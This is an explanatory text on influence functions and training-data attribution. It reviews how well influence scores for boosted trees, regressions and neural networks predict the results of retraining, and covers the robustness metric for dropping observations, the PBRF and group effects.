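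Keeping the questions fixed works only when removing the example would not have changed them. Sharchilev and colleagues compared LeafRefit's rankings with those from actual retraining on census data. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the result was 1.00 for training examples whose removal left the questions unchanged and 0.10 for the others. All four of their datasets had class labels rather than numerical targets. When they planted wrong labels, their methods detected them almost as well as a simple detector based on the probability of the opposite label.

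*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) reports the broadest test with numerical targets. Eight of its 22 datasets had such targets, including concrete strength, power plant output, life expectancy and wine quality. They ranged from 768 to 48,346 examples. The paper compared eight influence methods on models trained with four popular gradient-boosting programs. On all eight datasets, the best boosted model had a lower error than the six other types of model tested.

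Their own main method, BoostIn, adapts TracIn by treating each tree as a training step. A training example affects a test example only in trees where both reach the same leaf. With squared loss, its effect on the leaf is roughly the gap between its residual and the leaf's value, divided by the number of training examples in the leaf. For the residual of 10 in the leaf above, this gives $5/3 \approx 1.7$, compared with a true change of 2.5. The gap has no upper limit, so an extreme target can dominate these scores too.

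Brophy and colleagues ran these tests, retraining after each removal or change:

- **Removal for one prediction.** They removed up to 2% of the training data, starting with the most helpful examples. LeafRefit raised the test loss most consistently, with BoostIn and LeafInfluence close behind.
- **Target editing.** They changed the targets of up to 2% of the examples. If the model's prediction was above the average target, the new value was half the average, and otherwise it was one and a half times the average. LeafRefit again ranked first, and BoostIn did less well.
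- **Removal for many predictions.** They added up scores over a validation set and removed up to half the training data. BoostIn and a simplified version of LeafInfluence did best.
- **Adding errors.** They replaced the targets of the most helpful examples with random values. BoostIn did the most damage.
- **Finding errors.** They replaced 40% of the targets at random and checked up to 30% of the data. BoostIn and the simplified LeafInfluence ranked slightly above plain loss, but all three found similar numbers of errors.

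These rankings combine regression with classification, so they do not show which method is best at finding wrong numerical targets. Brophy and colleagues did separate the two kinds of task when they measured how much the methods agreed with each other, and they found much less agreement on the regression datasets. The choice of method may therefore matter more for numerical targets than for class labels.

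The test designs also suit class labels better than numbers. In the error-finding test, the new targets came from anywhere between the smallest and largest in the dataset. For a target near the middle of that range, one replacement in ten would land within 5% of the range from the original value, but the test counts even these small changes as full errors. The edited targets depend on where zero is on the scale. If the average life expectancy is 70 years, an edit produces 35 or 105, but for a quantity that varies only between 0.9 and 1, an edit would produce about 0.5 or 1.4, well outside that range.

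Surprisingly, direct leave-one-out retraining did only slightly better than random removal in the first test. Its top example was the most influential one, but on average, removing its top two examples raised the test loss less than removing the top one alone. Removing even one example can change the questions in the trees, after which the old scores no longer apply. Recalculating the scores after every removal helped all the methods. BoostIn was also faster. For one prediction on the power-plant data, it scored the training set in about 1 second, compared with 3,390 seconds for leave-one-out retraining and 26,201 for LeafInfluence.

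There is far less evidence for numerical targets than for class labels. Several groups have measured how many mislabeled emails, digits and photographs they could find using influence scores, and some compared the results with those from plain loss. Brophy and colleagues' study is the main test of this kind for numerical targets, but it combines its error-finding results with those for classification. The 2025 experiment on concrete data in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* tested predictions about removing examples, not ways to find errors.

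### Reversing a finding by dropping a few observations

Economists often fit a regression to learn whether a policy worked, and care mainly about one coefficient. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked how few observations an analyst would have to drop to reverse such a finding. Trying every set is impractical because a dataset of 400 observations has about a billion sets of four, which would take over 33 years at one second each.

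They use influence functions to find a promising set:

1. Choose the quantity of interest, such as a coefficient or the end of its confidence interval.
2. For each observation, calculate the rate at which this quantity changes with the observation's weight.
3. Sort the observations by how far dropping each one would move the quantity in the desired direction.
4. Add up the estimated effects from the top until they are large enough to reverse the finding.
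5. Drop those observations and fit the regression again.

If the last step reverses the finding, the result is certain even if the estimates were rough. The dropped observations can be correct. For example, the line fitted to the five points has a slope of 0.2, and dropping the correct point (1, 2) changes it to −0.7. The method predicts a slope of −0.16, which has the right sign but understates the change because the point has high leverage.

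Their most striking example is a trial of microcredit (small loans) in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The regression estimated that access to microcredit lowered business profits by $4.55 per fortnight, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88.

| Households dropped | Estimated effect on profit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.55 | 5.88 |
| 1 | +0.40 | 3.19 |
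| 15 | +7.03 | 2.55 |

Dropping one household reversed the sign of microcredit's estimated effect on profits, and dropping 15, less than 0.1% of the sample, produced a statistically significant gain. The original estimate was not significant, so dropping the one household did not overturn an established effect. But that household accounted for about 70% of the squared standard error, so its profit must have been extreme. The gain found after dropping 15 households is not good evidence that microcredit raises profits, because the method chose those households because dropping them would produce a gain.

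The Oregon Medicaid study is a better test of a firm conclusion. Oregon allocated places in a public health insurance programme by lottery, and the study found that insurance improved seven measures of health. For one of them, not being in poor health, the estimate was 0.099 with a standard error of 0.018. Dropping 155 people, or 0.66% of the sample, made the estimate slightly negative, and dropping 219 made it significantly negative. For one count of healthy days, dropping only 10 people removed the statistical significance. Across the seven measures, refitting the model without the dropped people confirmed every predicted change of sign and every predicted loss of significance, but only five of the seven predicted reversals to a significant negative effect.

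A statistically significant estimate can still change sign when a small share of the data is dropped, because the standard error shrinks as the sample grows, while the effect of dropping a fixed share does not. Broderick and colleagues' results imply that, to a first approximation, removing a share $\alpha$ of $N$ observations cannot reverse the sign of an estimate more than $\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}$ standard errors from zero. With 22,000 people and $\alpha = 0.01$, this limit is about 15 standard errors, far above the usual significance threshold of 2. Many estimates below the limit also keep their sign, depending on how influence is spread across the observations. Some of the findings Broderick and colleagues examined survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

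A finding can be fragile even when nothing is wrong with the data. In simulations with 5,000 observations, a correct model and no outliers, dropping less than 1% of the observations could reverse the sign of the estimate when the noise was large enough. Broderick and colleagues also found, in a study of cash payments to Mexican families, that removing extreme outcomes did not necessarily make findings less fragile. They advise against discarding fragile findings and suggest being more cautious about applying them to other populations.

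The approximation is most accurate when few observations need to be removed. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene activity, argues that errors for larger sets matter little because a finding that changes only when many observations are removed is not fragile. Broderick and colleagues go further and say that the approximation would have identified any small set that could reverse the finding.

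That is too strong, because influential observations can make one another look less influential. Suppose 1,000 points lie on the line $y = x$, half at $x = 1$ and half at $x = -1$, and a faulty point at (100, −100) appears twice. A line through the origin fitted to all 1,002 points has a slope of −0.90. The method predicts that dropping both copies would raise the slope only to −0.81, and that dropping any other set could not make it positive either. Dropping both copies actually raises it to 1. The method still ranks the two copies at the top. An analyst can therefore catch this failure by refitting without the top few observations, even when the method predicts no reversal.

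## Whether the scores predict the result of retraining

An economist can check a predicted reversal by rerunning the regression once, but checking a neural network's influence scores takes another training run for each example removed. Researchers have therefore usually tested a hundred scores or fewer at a time. Their results conflict, partly because the scores predict the result of retraining more accurately for some networks than for others, and partly because the researchers retrained in different ways.

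### The original evidence

Koh and Liang removed training examples one at a time, retrained the model, and compared the change in test loss with the influence score. Their first model was a logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. For a test image that the model misclassified, they removed each of the 500 training images with the largest scores, positive or negative, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For the support vector machine that separates 1s from 7s, scores from the smoothed hinge loss had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes across the 100 most influential images.

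The convolutional network with 2,616 parameters was a harder case, because its loss is not convex and its training had not converged. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation was still 0.86.

Koh and Liang started each retraining run of this network from the fitted parameters, not from scratch, and trained for another 30,000 steps without the example. The starting point makes no difference for the other two models, because their penalised losses each have a single lowest point. A network's loss has many low points, and a run from new random parameters may end at a different one. The experiment therefore shows how the trained network would change if training continued without an example. Someone explaining a prediction may instead want to know what network would have resulted if the example had been left out from the start.

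Because training was unfinished, the extra steps also changed the network even with no example removed. When Koh and Liang trained for another 500,000 steps on all the data, the training loss fell from 0.14 to 0.12. A correlation does not reveal such a shift if it is the same for every removed example. It also does not reveal errors of scale, so scores that were all half the true effect would still have a correlation of 1.

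### Deeper and wider networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far this result extends, again retraining from the fitted parameters. They began with networks small enough to compute the inverse Hessian exactly, trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between scores and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on the squared parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably. The stochastic solver did only slightly worse than the exact inverse, so it was not the main cause of the low correlations.

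They then tested standard image networks. For each one, they chose two test images, the one with the highest loss and one with a middling loss, and removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time. The table lists the rank correlations, with the networks roughly in order of depth.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, middling loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
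|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Basu and colleagues concluded that influence scores are fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deep ones. The MNIST results fit this, but the CIFAR-10 results are mixed. Correlations on CIFAR-10 were mostly higher than on MNIST, and three of the five networks did better without weight decay. Each correlation was calculated from one test image and 40 training images. With so few points, two unrelated lists would have a correlation above 0.3 or below -0.3 about one time in twenty. The decline with depth on MNIST is therefore more convincing than any comparison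 between two neighbouring rows.

The choice of examples mattered as much as the choice of network. When Basu and colleagues repeated Koh and Liang's test on the small convolutional network, the rank correlation for the 100 most influential training images ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the test image. The correlations were much lower for 100 training images with low scores, around the 30th percentile. A high correlation for the most influential images is therefore weak evidence that the scores are accurate for the other training images, or for another prediction.

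### When noise hides the effect

On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for two test images, but this is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems. They removed one photograph from about 1.2 million and trained for two more passes through the data. When they did the same training without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one photograph is unlikely to change the loss by as much as 0.679. They accordingly described their ground truth as noisy.

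Noise in retraining limits the correlation that even a perfect score could reach. Suppose the true effects of different training examples have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the test loss varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a researcher retrains once without each example, the correlation between the true effects and the measured changes will be about

$$\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.05^2}} \approx 0.2.$$

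Averaging 25 runs for each example cuts the noise to 0.01 and raises the limit to about 0.7. A low correlation with single runs can therefore result from either bad scores or a noisy measurement. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues (2023) on tiny digit and CIFAR-10 datasets, variation between random seeds hid the effects of most single examples, which suggests that this problem is common.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) thought the cause of the fragility was still unclear, so in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* they first verified influence functions on convex problems and then examined the metrics and procedures that other researchers had used to validate them.

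Panda and colleagues built the noise into the definition of influence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a network is trained with or without an example, and an observer sees only the network's test loss. The example is influential if the observer can often tell which way the coin fell. They measure this with a number $\mu$. Telling the two cases apart is as hard as telling whether a value was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean $\mu$, where both have a standard deviation of 1. With the figures above, a typical effect of 0.01 and noise of 0.05, $\mu$ is 0.2, so the observer would do little better than guess.

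They also show that an average effect can be a poor basis for choosing which example to remove. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, and removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but a developer who retrains once should remove the first example, while one who trains many networks and keeps the best should remove the second. Panda and colleagues argue that a single number is still enough in practice, because training combines so many small steps that the resulting distributions are roughly normal.

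Their algorithm estimates $\mu$ during one training run, and it chose mostly the same examples across seeds. A useful score must be consistent, but consistency does not make it accurate. For example, ranking the training examples by file name would give the same order every time without predicting the result of retraining.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a different explanation for the poor correlations. They argued that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the leave-one-out effect, and they divided the difference between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

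- **Warm-start gap.** Retraining from the fitted parameters can lead to a different network than retraining from the original random ones.
- **Proximity gap.** Damping penalises movement away from the fitted parameters, and ordinary retraining does not.
- **Non-convergence gap.** If training stopped early, retraining also continues the unfinished training.
- **Linearisation error.** The formula extends a straight line from a very small change in weight to complete removal.
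- **Solver error.** The software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

The gaps come from asking a different question, and the errors come from answering it imprecisely. To separate the two, Bae and colleagues defined a target that already contains the three gaps, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). In words, it gives the parameters that raise the loss on the removed example while keeping the network's predictions on the training set, and the parameters themselves, close to what they were. Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training stopped, $f_i$ for the new network's output on training input $x_i$, and $f_i^s$ for the old network's output. The new parameters are

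$$\arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(f_i, f_i^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises changed predictions, the second removes example $z$, and the third is the damping. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which is the loss minus its straight-line approximation at the old output:

$$D_i(f_i, f_i^s) = \ell(f_i, y_i) - \ell(f_i^s, y_i) - \nabla \ell(f_i^s, y_i)^T (f_i - f_i^s),$$

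where $\ell$ is the loss as a function of the output. For squared loss this is simply $(f_i - f_i^s)^2$, so the training targets disappear and the old predictions take their place. Without the second term, the minimum would be at $\theta^s$ even if training had stopped early. The target therefore leaves out any change that comes from merely training for longer.

The one-parameter model with targets 2, 3 and 10 shows the difference. Its best parameter is 5, but in this example training stopped at 4. The table compares three changes in the parameter, all calculated without damping, after one target is removed.

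| Target removed | Training continues to the minimum | PBRF | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.5 | +1.0 | +0.67 |
| 3 | +2.0 | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| 10 | −1.5 | −3.0 | −2.00 |

Continued training adds 1.5 to every change in the PBRF column, because the parameter was still rising when training stopped. The influence estimates are two-thirds of the PBRF values, which is the usual shortfall for examples with a leverage of one-third. In this small model, continued training shifts every target by the same amount, so the targets are in the same order in all three columns. In a network, the effect of continued training can differ each time, and then the ranking changes too.

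Bae and colleagues trained each network, removed 20 random training examples one at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with the results of three procedures. The table gives the rank correlations for MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from fitted parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
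| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The scores had no consistent relationship with either kind of retraining, but they tracked the PBRF well, with ordinary correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. Bae and colleagues measured the five parts by how much each changed the network's outputs, and the three gaps were generally far larger than the two errors. For an eight-layer network trained to reproduce MNIST digits, the gaps were 20.7, 14.3 and 11.4, while the linearisation error was close to zero and the solver error was 0.3. For a small language model, the errors were larger, at 5.0 and 3.3, but the gaps ranged from 31 to 62. For logistic regression, all five parts were close to zero.

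These results partly conflict with those of Basu and colleagues, who had reported that retraining from scratch and from fitted parameters gave similar results. Bae and colleagues point out that earlier tests had used strong weight decay or trained to convergence, which shrinks the warm-start and non-convergence gaps but is not how developers usually train networks. They also found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts. They chose training examples at random, which made the results of retraining harder to predict because a random example usually has a much smaller effect than a top-ranked one.

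Another experiment suggests that continued training explains much of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues trained a fitted network further, once on all the data and once without one example, and added the difference between the two sets of parameters to the fitted network. On four datasets, the correlation between the scores and the resulting test losses was 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary retraining from the fitted parameters. In these cases, the scores predicted part of the result of actual training once the effect of the extra steps was removed.

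The PBRF has since become a common target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it after citing four studies that found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still reports that the original formulation performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid that formulation's unrealistic assumptions.

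However, agreement with the PBRF can't show that an example caused a prediction in the usual sense, that the network wouldn't have made the prediction if it had been trained without the example. The PBRF describes how a trained network would change if somebody edited it to fit one photograph less well while keeping its other predictions nearly fixed. If the training data contained a hundred similar photographs, the network might have learned the same thing just as well without that one. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that the PBRF may not match retraining, but argue that most uses of influence functions don't need it to.

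### Removing groups of examples

The effects of groups are easier to measure, because removing a thousand examples usually changes a model by more than the noise between runs, but harder to estimate, because the formula assumes a small change. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested the estimates for groups on penalised logistic regressions for five datasets, including the spam, hospital and dog-and-fish data from 2017. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature value or a label. Others were clusters of similar examples, were random, or contained the most helpful or harmful examples for one test case.

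They added up the scores in each group and compared the total with the result of retraining without that group. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, even when the totals were far from the true effects. Most totals were too small, although this did not hold for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

In the regression with a duplicated bad point at (5, 1), removing both copies raises the prediction at $x = 5$ by 6.75, but the influence estimate is only 0.84 for each copy, or 1.69 in total. The understatement comes from the copies' leverage, which is 0.375 each. The estimate for $k$ identical copies equals the true change multiplied by one minus $k$ times the leverage of each copy. This factor is $1 - 2 \times 0.375 = 0.25$ here, and $1.69/0.25$ gives the correct 6.75. Koh and colleagues derive the same correction for classifiers such as logistic regression, where it is approximate.

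The totals would rank the groups perfectly if this factor were the same for every group, but it generally varies. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets in which the totals were nearly unrelated to more accurate estimates of the effects, or even had the opposite sign. They could not fully explain why the rankings were so good on real data, and they left open whether the pattern would hold for neural networks. Bae and colleagues later found that the linearisation error for a small network rose sharply as they removed more of the data, starting from 10%.

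The rankings also held up for groups that already existed in the data. Koh and colleagues scored the workers who wrote the sentence pairs in MNLI, and the rank correlation with retraining was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the type of text. The most productive worker had written 35,000 examples but had a harmful total score, and Koh and colleagues reported that retraining without those examples made the model worse overall.

 

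Those two findings contradict each other, because removing harmful examples should improve a model. The account therefore probably contains a sign error. The safer finding is that the number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence.

The understatement also affects single examples when a model has about as many parameters as training examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed their leverage correction for this case. Koh and Liang's MNIST regression was a more favourable case, with seven training images per parameter. Rubinstein and Hopkins also describe a way to poison a training set that ordinary influence scores would miss but their corrected scores would detect.

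### Different questions, different rankings

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extend Bae and colleagues' argument. They point out that an influence score depends on three choices: which behaviour of the model to measure, how to change the training data, and how the model responds to that change. Two scores that differ in any of these can disagree even if both are exactly right.

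They tested this on a penalised logistic regression trained on photographs of clothing. Its loss has a single lowest point, so neither random seeds nor unfinished training could affect the results, and they could compute the quantities they compared almost exactly. The rankings changed greatly with how the model was assumed to respond to each example. The ranking based on one gradient step per example was nearly unrelated to the ranking from the inverse Hessian, which describes training to a new minimum. TracIn adds up the effects of single steps, so it can disagree with influence functions even when both are accurate.

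Rankings of training examples by their influence on the loss for a test image also differed significantly from rankings by their influence on the logit of its correct class. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 2 and the only other class has a logit of 1, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.73. If a training example raises these logits to 2.5 and 2, it supports the correct answer as measured by the logit, but it lowers the probability to 0.62 and so raises the loss.

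When Li and colleagues kept all three choices fixed, the remaining disagreement was approximation error, which grew with the size of the change to the training weights. A fair test therefore has to compare a score with the quantity it estimates. The person using the score still has to decide whether that quantity is the right one for their purpose.

### How accurate the scores need to be

Someone looking for wrong labels needs only a ranking that puts most of them near the top. Scores can produce such a ranking even if they are ten times too small or match the PBRF instead of retraining. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the images in a small MNIST training set, and ranking the images by self-influence, computed from the PBRF, put over 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20%. In such tests the researcher knows which labels are wrong, and in practice a person checks each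 label before changing it, so a bad score mainly wastes time.

Success at finding wrong labels is weak evidence that the scores predict retraining, because plain loss can also find wrong labels, and it doesn't estimate how retraining would change any other prediction. Bae and colleagues note that many researchers turned to this kind of test because influence scores matched retraining so poorly.

Removing examples to improve a model requires more. The total effect on the held-out data must have the right sign, and the ranking must hold for the whole group that is removed. A developer can check this by retraining once or a few times and measuring the error on separate test data. Paying suppliers requires even more, because the payments depend on the sizes of the scores, which can be badly wrong even when the ranking is nearly perfect.

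Explaining a single prediction depends most on accurate scores and offers the fewest ways to check them. The reader relies on a handful of scores for one test example, with no correct answers to compare them to. Good average results for a network do not show that a particular list is accurate, since the rank correlation for Koh and Liang's small network varied widely between test images. Nor does it show accuracy if the listed photographs look plausible, because photographs that merely resemble the test image look plausible too.

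A more reliable approach is to remove the top-ranked examples together, retrain from several random seeds, and measure how much the prediction changes, then repeat this with an equal number of random examples that have the same labels. If removing the top-ranked examples changes the prediction clearly more, they mattered as a group. Measuring the effect of a single example would take many more runs, and for most examples the effect may be too small to detect.
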